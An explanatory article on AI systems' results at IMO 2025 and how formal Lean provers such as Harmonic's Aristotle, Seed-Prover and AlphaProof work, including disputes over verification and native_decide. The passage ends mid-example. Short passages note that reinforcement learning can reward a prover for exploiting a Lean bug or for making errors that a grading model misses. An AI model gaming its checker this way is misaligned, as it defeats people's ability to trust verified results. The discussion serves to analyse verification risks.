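# Harmonic and other AI systems at IMO 2025 and in formal theorem proving

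## What did each AI system score at IMO 2025, and under what conditions?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly mathematics contest for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six contestants, who sit two exams on consecutive days. Each exam lasts four and a half hours and has three problems. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. A complete solution earns 7 points, so a perfect score on all six problems is 42. Contestants work alone with pen and paper and must write full proofs. The 2025 contest took place on Australia's Sunshine Coast, with exams on 15 and 16 July.

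Several AI companies ran their systems on the same six problems. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a reader has to judge. ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle wrote formal proofs, in a computer language precise enough for a program to check every step.

That language was Lean, which is also the name of the program that does the checking. Proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A small core program, the kernel, decides whether a proof is valid. Before any of this can start, someone has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation, called the formal statement, fixes what the proof has to prove. A very short one looks like this:

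```lean
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by
  sorry
```

The claim is `padicValNat 2 8 = 3`. Mathlib defines `padicValNat` as the number of times one number divides another, so the line states that 2 divides 8 exactly three times (8 = 2 × 2 × 2). `sorry` is a placeholder that a prover must replace with steps the kernel accepts. This claim is a small step in Aristotle's solution to Problem 3, according to *Harmonic* (2025), a thread by Harmonic's Alex Meiburg on Zulip, the chat forum of Lean users.

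Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, who also runs the brokerage Robinhood, founded Harmonic in 2023 to build what they call mathematical superintelligence. In a press release of 28 July 2025, Harmonic reported that it had raised $100 million that month at a valuation of nearly $900 million.

### The four results

Most public information about the four runs comes from the companies themselves. The main accounts are Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) for Google DeepMind, an announcement by ByteDance Seed (2025), and the Harmonic Team's paper *Aristotle* (2025). A July 2025 Reuters story in GDN Online and Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) cover OpenAI's run.

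| System | Score | Problems solved | Form of the proof | Time taken | Who translated the problem | Who checked the proof | Date announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35/42 | 1–5 | Natural language | Within the 4.5-hour contest limit | Nobody: the model read the official text | IMO coordinators | 21 July 2025 |
| Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35/42, by OpenAI's account | 1–5 | Natural language | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Nobody: the model read the official text | Three former IMO medallists whom OpenAI recruited | 19 July 2025 |
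| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | 30/42 (2/7/7/7/7/0) | 2–5; Problem 1 after the deadline | Lean, with a separate geometry program for Problem 2 | Three days, plus four for Problem 1 | Humans, by hand | Lean and the geometry program; the IMO certified the score | 23 July 2025 |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | No official score; five full solutions are worth 35 | 1–5 | Lean, with a separate geometry solver for Problem 2 | No figure published | Harmonic, by hand; another AI system proposed the answers | Lean and the geometry solver; no sign of IMO certification | 28 July 2025 |

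The coordinators who marked Gemini's solutions also grade the students. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025), vEnhance, a coordinator at both contests, says that each problem has a marking scheme before the exam that sets how many points typical kinds of partial progress earn. According to Luong and Lockhart, the coordinators applied the same criteria to Gemini as to students.

The IMO's approval covers only the solutions, not the methods that produced them. In the IMO's closing statement, which a forum member copied into Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), its president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, "including the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement". One volunteer grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), disputes that any of the AI solutions were "officially graded". Google put its solutions online, so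 readers can check them without relying on that label.

OpenAI's score of 35 is less well verified. Joseph Myers, an IMO 2025 coordinator and Mathlib contributor, said in Jiang's thread that he didn't think any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had assessed OpenAI's scripts. OpenAI recruited medallists to grade them, but they could not simply apply the IMO's marking schemes, which are not public. OpenAI published the proofs, which are terse and oddly written. One reader on the forum complained that the score would depend on how charitable the grader was, but nobody in that discussion pointed to an error.

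ByteDance gave the most detailed timings. Its geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds. Seed-Prover needed one day for Problem 5 and three days each for Problems 3 and 4, whose proofs are 2,000 and 4,000 lines of Lean long, respectively. On Problem 1 it had only the correct construction by the deadline, and the IMO gave it 2 points. It found a proof of Problem 1, also 4,000 lines long, after four more days of search, which was too late to count toward its score.

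No public source shows that the IMO certified Harmonic's result. The company did follow the IMO's timetable, posting a week before its announcement that the IMO Board had asked it to wait until 28 July. But *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, the press release and the later paper describe the performance only as "gold medal-level" or "gold-medal-equivalent" and mention no coordinators. Google and ByteDance both put their certification in the opening paragraphs of their announcements, and Harmonic would have had every reason to do the same. Harmonic instead stresses that its proofs needed no human checker because Lean had verified them, and it published the files. This is good evidence that the proofs are sound, with some reservations about particular files, but it doesn't show how long the run took or who helped.

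### Beside the students

Gemini and OpenAI's model both scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff. The cutoffs for silver and bronze were 28 and 19, so Seed-Prover's 30 was in the lower part of the silver range. News reports in July 2025 listed 67 gold medallists among 630 contestants, but the official table in the IMO's *Results* now lists 72. Either count is about one contestant in nine. Five students had perfect scores, according to an AFP story in Dawn, and no AI system did.

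A score of 35, with five full solutions and a zero, was also common among human contestants. British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that three of the six members of the British team scored this way. The models available to the public at the time did far worse. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, Johns Hopkins mathematician Emily Riehl reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and two OpenAI models produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test by the evaluation site MathArena.

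### Problem 6

All four systems failed on the last problem, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles may differ in size, but they must follow the grid lines and may not overlap.

The minimum is 2,112 tiles, while the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal uncovered takes 4,048. On a 4 × 4 grid, leaving the diagonal uncovered takes six tiles, but five are enough if the uncovered squares are in column 2 of the top row, column 4 of the second, column 1 of the third and column 3 of the fourth. A single 2 × 2 tile then covers the centre, and four dominoes fit around it like the blades of a pinwheel. Solving the problem requires finding the large-scale version of this pattern and proving that no other arrangement uses fewer tiles.

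Students found it nearly as hard. Six of the 630 solved it completely and 569 got no points, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while Problem 6 was much harder than anything any system had solved. With no problem of intermediate difficulty, a stronger and a weaker system could easily both score 35, so the scores of Gemini, OpenAI's model and Aristotle can't be used to rank them.

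### Who found the answers?

The conditions differed too, and the sharpest argument was about "determine" problems, which ask the solver to find an answer and then prove it correct. Myers (2025) noted in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all five non-geometry problems were of this type. Problem 3, for example, defines a family of functions on the positive integers and asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) never exceeds c × n for any function f in the family. Students had to find the answer, 4, before they could prove it.

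A Lean statement of such a problem can leave the answer blank, so that the prover has to find both the answer and the proof. It can also include the answer, as in "the smallest such constant is 4", which leaves only the proof. Most public tests of Lean provers included the answer in the statement.

After Harmonic's livestream on 28 July, Myers asked in Meiburg's thread whether the AI had received the problems "in easy mode, with the answer included". Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied the next day that a separate system had proposed the answers and had given the Lean prover only the final answer, without the reasoning behind it. He added that Harmonic had no more to share on how the other system worked.

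If Achim's account is right, no human supplied the answers, and the objection is much weaker. Jason Rute, a regular on the forum, recalled in Myers's thread that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 Lean prover, had worked similarly. Its developers got candidate answers from Gemini, and AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each one, which quickly eliminated the wrong ones.

Still, the arrangement was easier than the students' exam in one respect. The Harmonic Team later wrote that the candidate answers came from a language model with basic mathematical programming tools. Such tools make it easy to work out small cases and guess the pattern. Contestants had only paper, and OpenAI reported that its model used no tools. Riehl also asked whether the separate system had produced complete formal statements or only answers for people to insert. Harmonic translated the problems by hand, according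 to the paper, which answers most of that question, but the team didn't explain how it chose among the candidates.

Having the answer in advance probably didn't help much on the problems that Aristotle solved. Seed-Prover had the right construction for Problem 1 but got only 2 points out of 7 for it, and the missing proof took four more days. Andy Jiang, another forum member, thought MathArena's results showed ordinary chat models sometimes getting every problem right except Problem 6, if one read their output generously. The answer mattered more on Problem 6, because a formal statement with the tempting but wrong answer of 4,048 is false, and no prover can prove it.

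### Statements, time and computing power

Both formal systems worked from their own companies' translations, although a shared version was available. Myers had posted Lean versions of all six problems on 16 July, the second exam day, and warned that companies which reported Lean results without a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability". The wording of a formal statement can change how hard the problem is. For instance, Myers stated Problem 1 with actual lines in the plane, and another forum member wondered whether a version using only whole numbers would be easier to prove. In June, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had raised a worse possibility in Jiang's thread, that a team could privately try several translations until it found one on which its machine made progress. There is no evidence that either company did this, but a shared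 statement would have ruled it out.

Achim replied that there had been no official AI competition and so no official Lean statements, and that the IMO would be the right body to organise them the following year. Myers agreed that it wasn't a competition. He wrote that he wanted scientific comparison, and that he believed the IMO had been ready to supply Lean versions if any company had wanted them. The organisers had concluded at the time that all the AI companies wanted the problems only in English.

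The systems also differed widely in how long they took. Gemini and OpenAI's model kept to the students' time limit, while Seed-Prover ran for days, much as AlphaProof and its companion geometry system had in 2024, when they took two to three days to score 28. There is no figure for Aristotle. Riehl asked on 31 July how long the whole process had taken, including both finding the answers and proving them. Nobody replied in Meiburg's thread, although Achim answered a different question there a week later. The Harmonic Team's paper gives no run time either. Riehl wrote in Scientific American that the formal systems "still needed days", but she was discussing Harmonic and ByteDance together and gave no number for Harmonic.

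Entrants given equal time can still use different amounts of computation, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. OpenAI did so, and its researcher Noam Brown told Reuters that the run was "very expensive" but would not say how much it cost. Harmonic used a model with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), ran many attempts in parallel and retrained the model on its own attempts as it worked. Google gave Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints for the IMO. Riehl compares the common practice of generating many solutions and submitting the best one to letting several students work separately and then hand in a single script, which would raise the students' scores too.

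### The announcements

OpenAI published its result on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. At the party, Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel. With her agreement, he reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt it was "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the event, when attention should be on the students. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the ceremony. OpenAI told Reuters that an IMO board member had given it permission to publish after the ceremony. The two accounts are compatible. The IMO had asked the companies that cooperated with it to hold their results until 28 July, and OpenAI was not one of them. On 21 July the IMO let the cooperating companies publish, and Google did so that day.

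ByteDance followed on 23 July. The ByteDance Seed Team's *ByteDance Seed Prover Achieves Silver Medal Score at IMO 2025* (2025) reported complete proofs of Problems 1 to 5, with links to the files. Harmonic was therefore not the first to announce formally verified gold-level performance at IMO 2025, and its press release of 28 July called Aristotle "among the first" AI models to achieve it.

"Among the first" is accurate, but the order of the announcements doesn't show which system finished sooner. ByteDance said its fifth proof came after the deadline and called its own result silver, while the Harmonic Team credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score. Both systems reached gold if late proofs count. Under the deadline, Seed-Prover has a certified score of 30, and Aristotle's result can't be classified until Harmonic publishes its run time.

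## How do Aristotle and its rivals find formal proofs?

Aristotle plans a proof in ordinary prose, breaks the plan into lemmas (smaller results used to prove the main one), and then searches for a Lean proof of each lemma one step at a time. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also relies on lemmas, but it writes a complete Lean proof and then revises it using Lean's error messages. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind ran on the 2024 IMO problems, searches step by step like Aristotle. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes complete proofs.

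### From a problem to a list of lemmas

Aristotle starts from the hand-written formal statement of the problem. As the Harmonic Team explains in *Aristotle*, a language model then takes four steps:

1. It writes an informal proof.
2. It reorganises that proof into a sequence of lemmas that build on each other and have very short proofs.
3. It translates the statement of each lemma into Lean, which is called autoformalization.
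4. It corrects the translations that produce error messages in Lean.

This gives the search a list of Lean statements to prove. A toy version, written as a single theorem with gaps, looks like this:

```lean
theorem result : 3 * 4 + 5 = 17 := by
  have h1 : 3 * 4 = 12 := by sorry
  have h2 : 12 + 5 = 17 := by sorry
  rw [h1, h2]
```

The last line derives the theorem from `h1` and `h2`. The search tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. Once it has proved a lemma, it can use that lemma in later proofs.

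The informal proof usually has gaps, and some of the translations are wrong, but neither can make the final proof unsound. If the model mistranslates a lemma and the search proves it, the mistranslated version is still true, though it may be useless. Only an error in the hand-written statement of the main problem would change what Aristotle proves.

If the main theorem is still unproved, the model gets its list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved. It keeps the proved lemmas and adds new ones. Its instructions mention that the proof may have failed because the strategy is unworkable or because the lemmas are too large for the search to prove directly. The new lemmas then go through translation, correction and search. At the IMO, Harmonic repeated this loop several times within individual attempts.

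The lemmas can contain ideas that the problem doesn't mention. For Problem 3, which concerns a family of functions f, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, and used it in several lemmas. Problem 1 is about lines through points in a triangle. A typical human proof uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to state in Lean. Aristotle found a more algebraic proof, using permutations that move every element.

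### A mistake in Problem 4

In Problem 4, each term of a sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the term before it. A proper divisor of a number is a divisor smaller than the number itself. The task is to find all starting numbers for which the sequence goes on forever. Starting from 6 gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the sequence stays at 6. Starting from 10 gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 and then 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, where the sequence stops because 7 has only one proper divisor.

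One of Aristotle's informal drafts considered an infinite sequence of positive integers in which a term is smaller than the one before it. According to the draft, the sequence then "becomes strictly decreasing", and this is possible only if it eventually becomes constant. Both steps are wrong, because a single drop doesn't show that every later term will drop too, and a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant. The draft used "decreasing" for sequences that fall at every step, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point.

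In Lean these are three different claims, so a proof can't substitute one for another without justification. Aristotle repaired the error and some related ones during formalization, and kept the main ideas of the draft. The comments in the final Lean file follow the repaired argument, so they also give a correct version in prose. Harmonic chose this example itself and has not published how often such repairs succeed.

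### How the search chooses a move

A Lean proof in progress has a state, which lists what is known and the claims that remain to be proved, called goals. A move, or tactic, is a command that changes the state.

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The goal is to prove that n + k ≤ m + k, given n ≤ m. The induction tactic replaces this goal with two new ones. The base case, n + 0 ≤ m + 0, follows from the assumption. The induction step is to show that if the claim holds for k, it also holds for k + 1, and one library theorem reduces this to what is already known. Both new goals must be proved, but any other tactic that worked could have replaced induction.

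In every search of this kind, one successful action is enough to prove a state, but an action succeeds only if the search proves every state it produces. Aristotle therefore tries the most promising action first and then works on the hardest resulting state, because work on the easier ones would be wasted if the hardest had no proof.

A language model guides these choices by proposing tactics for the current state (the policy) and rating how promising a state is (the value function). Aristotle uses one model for both, and it is far larger than AlphaProof's, which has 3 billion parameters.

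To choose among the proposed tactics, the search has to balance those that have done well so far against those it has hardly tried. The standard rule is called PUCT, and Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021), in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, set it out in roughly this form:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))
```

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, and P(a) is the probability the policy assigns to it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries across all actions from this state. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The search picks the action with the highest score.

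Here is an example with invented numbers, where c = 1 and the search has made 16 tries, so that √N = 4:

| Tactic | Q | P | Tries | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 0.60 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.50 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 × 4 / 6 = 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Splitting into cases | 0.30 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 4 / 2 = 0.60 | 0.90 |

Splitting into cases has the lowest average, but the search has tried it only once, so its large bonus gives it the highest score. If the second try goes badly and the average falls to 0.20, the score drops to about 0.61, and the search goes back to induction, which now scores 0.79.

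Induction then produces two goals. If the value function rates the base case at 0.9 and the induction step at 0.3, the search works on the induction step. AlphaProof chooses with the same formula, but replaces Q with 1 − Q, so a low rating gives a high score. Aristotle picks the state with the lowest lower confidence bound, which is the rating minus an allowance for uncertainty. A state the search has barely explored can therefore count as hard even if its rating is fairly good.

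Harmonic uses a variant of PUCT that estimates P, the prior probability of an action, differently. A model can write the same step in many ways, which splits the step's probability among the wordings and makes a good step look unlikely. Aristotle therefore samples a batch of actions, groups those with the same effect, and uses each group's share of the batch as P.

### Duplicates, dead ends and false goals

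Proof search is harder than chess in some ways. Lample and colleagues point out that a weak chess move doesn't necessarily lose the game, but a bad tactic can replace a provable goal with an unprovable one, and the search may then waste a lot of time on it. The number of possible tactics is also unlimited. Aristotle and AlphaProof sample a few at a time, and more at states the search keeps returning to.

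Both systems also look for duplicate states. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same state, just as different move orders in chess can lead to the same position. Aristotle merges states that have the same goals, assumptions and variable names, so it never has to solve the same state twice. In Czech and colleagues' chess engine, merging positions reduced memory use by 30% to 70%, depending on the position.

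Some goals are false, often because of an earlier mistake in translating a lemma. For each state with a single goal, Aristotle can try to prove the goal's negation, and it drops the state if it succeeds. Disproving statements is also useful for finding mistakes. When Harmonic ran Aristotle on a few chapters of the Lean version of Terence Tao's analysis textbook, it disproved four exercises. One required an error to be strictly smaller than a multiple of the distance between two points, which is impossible when the points are the same, because both quantities are then zero.

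At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof narrowed down candidate answers by trying to disprove them. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, report that a search of at most ten minutes per candidate disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2. For Problem 6, the hardest of the contest, it disproved only 7%.

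### Learning before and during the attempt

Both systems learn to search by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by training on its successful attempts. Aristotle searches for proofs of a large collection of statements, many of them machine-translated from ordinary mathematics. Harmonic then filters out the trivial proofs and trains the policy on the rest. The value function learns from proved states and from nearby states that Aristotle disproved or failed to prove after considerable effort. Harmonic also presents intermediate states to the model as if they were theorems, so one long proof yields many training examples.

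AlphaProof's training followed the same pattern. Hubert and colleagues report that a version of Gemini turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements, and that AlphaProof then used about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day) trying to prove or disprove them. Many of the translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic produces several goals, only the longest branch counts, which favours splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty.

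Aristotle continues training while it works on a hard problem. It tries to prove the main problem and its lemmas, and if the main problem is still unsolved, it retrains on the records of those searches and tries again. Harmonic calls this test-time training. It lets the system apply what it learned from one proof sketch to the lemmas of another.

AlphaProof gets its extra practice from variants of the problem. Gemini writes simpler, more general or analogous versions, and the most promising ones serve as starting points for more. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements for each problem, and training on them is why AlphaProof took days over each problem it solved in 2024. Aristotle practises on lemmas that come from a plan for the proof, while many of AlphaProof's variants are only related to the problem.

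### Writing the whole proof at once

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Seed-Prover to write several lemmas first and then a main proof that uses them, rather than search over single moves. Because each lemma stands alone, Lean can accept some of them even when the whole proof fails. Seed-Prover saves the proved lemmas for later attempts to use. Its training reward is 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for not starting with lemmas.

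The system has three levels of effort:

- **Light:** the model makes 8 to 16 separate attempts and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, using Lean's error messages and its own summaries of earlier attempts. This takes one to two hours.
- **Medium:** the model does the same for the main problem, but also runs a separate light search on each difficult lemma that it failed to prove. The final proof can be more than 1,000 lines long.
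- **Heavy:** the model first proposes thousands of conjectures about the problem (5,000 by default) and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses a few hundred of the best in a medium search for the main proof.

At IMO 2025, medium effort was enough for Problem 5, while Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed heavy effort.

The conjectures are the largest difference from Aristotle's method. Aristotle starts with an attempted proof of the whole problem, so its first lemmas depend on having a plan, whereas Seed-Prover's heavy setting can start with conjectures before it has one. If the problem is about an unknown function, for instance, the model might conjecture that the function never takes the same value twice, or that it is periodic. The system ranks proved facts higher if it rarely managed to prove them, because these often turn out to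 be crucial.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 uses lemmas mainly to produce training data. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, write a proof plan and a Lean sketch with gaps marked `sorry`. A much smaller 7-billion-parameter prover then filled the gaps one by one, and could use earlier subgoals as assumptions. Once all the gaps were filled, the team joined the pieces into a complete proof and put DeepSeek-V3's reasoning in front of it. They trained the new model on a few hundred of these examples to reason in prose and then write the whole proof. After that, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model mainly for proofs that Lean accepted.

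DeepSeek released the model's weights in two sizes, 671 billion and 7 billion parameters, so other researchers can run and modify it. Ren and colleagues named IMO-level problems as a goal for future work.

### Geometry

Aristotle and Seed-Prover both use a separate program for geometry problems, because Lean's library has little support for olympiad geometry. Harmonic's engine, Yuclid, follows the approach of AlphaGeometry, an earlier Google DeepMind system. It applies geometric rules to the known facts and uses algebra to derive relations between angles and lengths. To save time, it first measures the diagram numerically and keeps only the rules that hold in it. Harmonic has published Yuclid's code.

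Often the known facts are not enough, and the solution requires adding a new point or line to the diagram. In ByteDance's Seed-Geometry, a language model proposes these additions. After each proposal, the engine derives everything it can. If it still hasn't proved the goal, the search keeps the most probable proposals and extends them. ByteDance trained the model on data from 230 million geometry problems that its engine generated. The team also tried a second model to estimate how many steps remained, but dropped it because its errors could make the search worse.

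### Which parts make the difference?

Several of the methods have published comparisons. The table uses three collections of formal problems: past IMO problems, problems from the Putnam contest for North American university students, and miniF2F, which consists mostly of school-level problems.

| Method | System | Comparison | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer search | AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes per problem against 12 TPU-hours | 33.2% against 43.7% of 258 past IMO problems |
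| Training on variants | AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours of search against 500 TPU-days with variants | 43.7% against 58.3% of the same problems |
| Separate work on hard lemmas | Seed-Prover | Light effort against light followed by medium | 201 against 331 of 657 Putnam problems |
| Reasoning in prose before the proof | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 32 attempts without it against 32 with it | 73.8% against 82.4% of 244 miniF2F problems |

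In every row, the better result also took more computation. The variant training used a thousand times as much computation as the search it beat, so the comparison doesn't show how much a longer search alone would have gained. The evidence for reasoning in prose is stronger. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek's model solved only 78.3% of the miniF2F problems, even with 8,192 attempts. At the average lengths Ren and colleagues report, those attempts total about 6 million tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 216,000 for the 32 attempts with reasoning. Part of the gain may come from training, though, because the reasoning mode had an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

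There are no comparable figures for Aristotle. The Harmonic Team reports that the lemmas "meaningfully improve performance" over search alone, and that test-time training let the model solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same search budget, but it gives no numbers for either claim. It also published no tests of merging states, trying negations or using a model of more than 200 billion parameters. Its evidence that comments in the Lean code help the search is indirect. Harmonic had to enforce the comments early in training, but later the model wrote them everywhere because reinforcement learning favoured them. No test of Seed-Prover separates the benefit of the conjectures from that of the extra days of computing.

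Despite these gaps in the evidence, the systems have much in common. All four learn from Lean's feedback and divide hard problems into smaller ones, although AlphaProof does this largely through tactics and problem variants. In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team cites the overlap with Seed-Prover as a sign that prose reasoning, lemmas and reinforcement learning from Lean are crucial. It also notes that step-by-step search and whole-proof generation reached gold-medal level at the same time, after two years of alternating in the lead on other benchmarks.

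That is good evidence that neither approach is necessary for IMO-level results, but it doesn't show that they are equally efficient, since Harmonic hasn't published its computing time. The two approaches also overlap. A single move in Aristotle can contain several tactics, and Seed-Prover gets Lean's feedback between drafts. ByteDance chose the step-by-step approach for geometry, where its model did much worse when it had to propose all the additions to a diagram at once.

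## What does a formal proof guarantee that a written one does not?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, and nobody has to read the argument to be sure of it. Someone still has to read the statement, because Lean doesn't check whether it matches the original problem. A written proof doesn't require translating the problem into a formal language, but its readers have to judge every step themselves.

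### Harmonic's case

In *Aristotle*, the Harmonic Team argues that checking a complicated natural-language proof can be almost as hard for a person as writing one. Its example is the draft for Problem 4 that used "decreasing" in three senses. Harmonic calls the general difficulty the "verification problem" and points to engineers who now write less code and spend more time checking AI-written code.

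Lean also helps with training. Reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and Lean provides one across many areas of mathematics. Human graders are slow, and although a model can grade written proofs quickly, the prover can learn to make errors that the grading model overlooks.

Emily Riehl makes a similar case in Scientific American. She imagines a letter from a stranger in Erode, the Indian birthplace of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. The letter may contain a brilliant proof or nonsense, and she would need hours to study every line. If the stranger had written the proof in a formal language, a program could check the logic, and she would only have to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

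In Riehl's experience, chatbots tend to be right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked made the same mistake in her field, assuming that a theory about ordinary categories carries over to certain infinite-dimensional ones. She concludes that when accuracy matters, people should demand formally verifiable proofs from AI.

Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, told TechCrunch that within the subjects Aristotle supports, "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content* (2025). In its press release, the company promised that Lean verifies every solution "down to foundational axioms", and that nobody therefore had to check the IMO proofs. Lean users began testing those claims on the published files within hours.

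### The argument over native_decide

Aristotle settled the small step in Problem 3, that 2 divides 8 exactly three times, with a single command:

```lean
example : padicValNat 2 8 = 3 := by
  native_decide
```

Lean can often settle such a claim by having the kernel calculate the answer. That doesn't work here, as Meiburg explained, because Mathlib defines `padicValNat` through a kind of recursion that the kernel can't evaluate. `native_decide` instead compiles the claim into machine code and runs it. If the result is "true", the kernel accepts the claim based on an extra axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which in effect assumes that compiled code gives correct answers. The compiler is much larger than the kernel, and a bug in it could let a false claim through.

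By Meiburg's count, the command appears once in Problem 3, four times in Harmonic's first proof of Problem 4 and eleven times in its second. Ten of those eleven uses also evaluate `padicValNat`. One of the four in the first proof checks that the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, which the kernel could have checked by itself. The other three involve sorting a finite set.

The Lean users disagreed about whether a proof with such a step still counts as formally verified, though nobody disputed that 2 divides 8 three times. Myers argued that it doesn't. He wrote that a proof that needs human review has the status of an informal solution, and that a formal one must depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He thought `native_decide`, like `sorry`, was reasonable while a proof is in progress but shouldn't appear in the finished version. Niels Voss, another forum member, would treat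 the extra axiom exactly like `sorry` whenever the prover might be trying to exploit the system.

Kim Morrison reviewed the uses of the command the morning after Harmonic's livestream and thought they were correct, but also wanted to keep it out of AI-generated proofs. Morrison described two of the uses as "scary" because evaluating the same expressions directly produces errors, and the proof relies on the default values that Lean substitutes. Myers suspected the cause was the formal statement of Problem 4, which picks divisors from a list by position, using an operation that returns a default value when the position doesn't exist. His own version of the statement avoided that operation.

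Achim defended the command as a powerful tool and said Harmonic rarely found correctness issues with it. He added that the company could switch it off for any run "with little reduction in performance", but saw no need to when training models to reason. Another forum member hoped that developers would make the command safe enough for AI systems to use freely, because known exploits were the main reason for checking such proofs by hand.

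The practical risk in these files is small because they use the command for narrow calculations and an experienced Lean developer has looked at them. But that review was human checking, so Harmonic's description of its proofs was too strong for Problems 3 and 4. If Achim is right that the loss in performance is small, Harmonic could have removed the objection by rerunning both problems without the command.

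Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* in February that Lean would no longer rely on one general axiom about compiled code. According to Lean's documentation, the command now runs the computation and adds each result, such as "this calculation gives true", as a separate axiom. Users still have to trust the compiler, but the proof's list of axioms now shows which results they are taking on trust.

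How much checking a proof needs also depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead, and recommends extra steps in some circumstances. Proofs from AI systems don't clearly belong to either group. Because the training reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, training can reward one that exploits a bug even if nobody intends to deceive.

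### Mismatched files and geometry

Harmonic published separate files for the problem statements and the solutions. Bhavik Mehta, a forum member, noticed that the theorems in the two sets didn't match. He didn't list the differences or suggest that they made any problem easier. But Lean's check of a proof covers only the theorem in the solution file, so anyone who had read only the statement file would have to compare the two.

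Mehta also found that the standard command for building the project didn't check any of the solutions, because the main file didn't import them. This was a packaging mistake, and another user, Martin Dvořák, reported that everything built properly on his computer. But someone who ran the standard command and saw no errors could have wrongly concluded that Lean had just verified the proofs.

The Harmonic Team says it requires "machine-verified solutions" for geometry too, but it verified its solution to Problem 2 with its own geometry solver, not Lean. ByteDance Seed likewise published its solution to Problem 2 as a PDF instead of a Lean file. Myers argued that geometry solutions are, strictly speaking, informal if they use a semi-formal language and rely on a diagram for facts such as the orientation of an angle. A formal proof has to derive such facts from the hypotheses, because measuring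 a diagram only shows that they hold in that drawing.

By Myers's standard, only two of Aristotle's five solutions were fully formal:

| Problem | Checker | What a reader must trust besides Lean's kernel and the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lean | Nothing more |
| 2 | Harmonic's geometry solver | The solver's rules, its code and its use of the diagram |
| 3 | Lean | The compiler, for one calculation |
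| 4 | Lean | The compiler, for four calculations in one proof and eleven in the other |
| 5 | Lean | Nothing more |

The other three may still be correct. Mathematicians routinely accept informal proofs, and the parts of Problems 3 and 4 that need review are tiny. The distinction matters more for a long proof, where a reader can't easily inspect every exception.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

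Even a proof that uses only the standard axioms can fail to prove what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is an invented mistranslation, along with a complete proof:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → n = p + q :=
  ⟨0, 0, fun h0 => absurd h0 Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
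```

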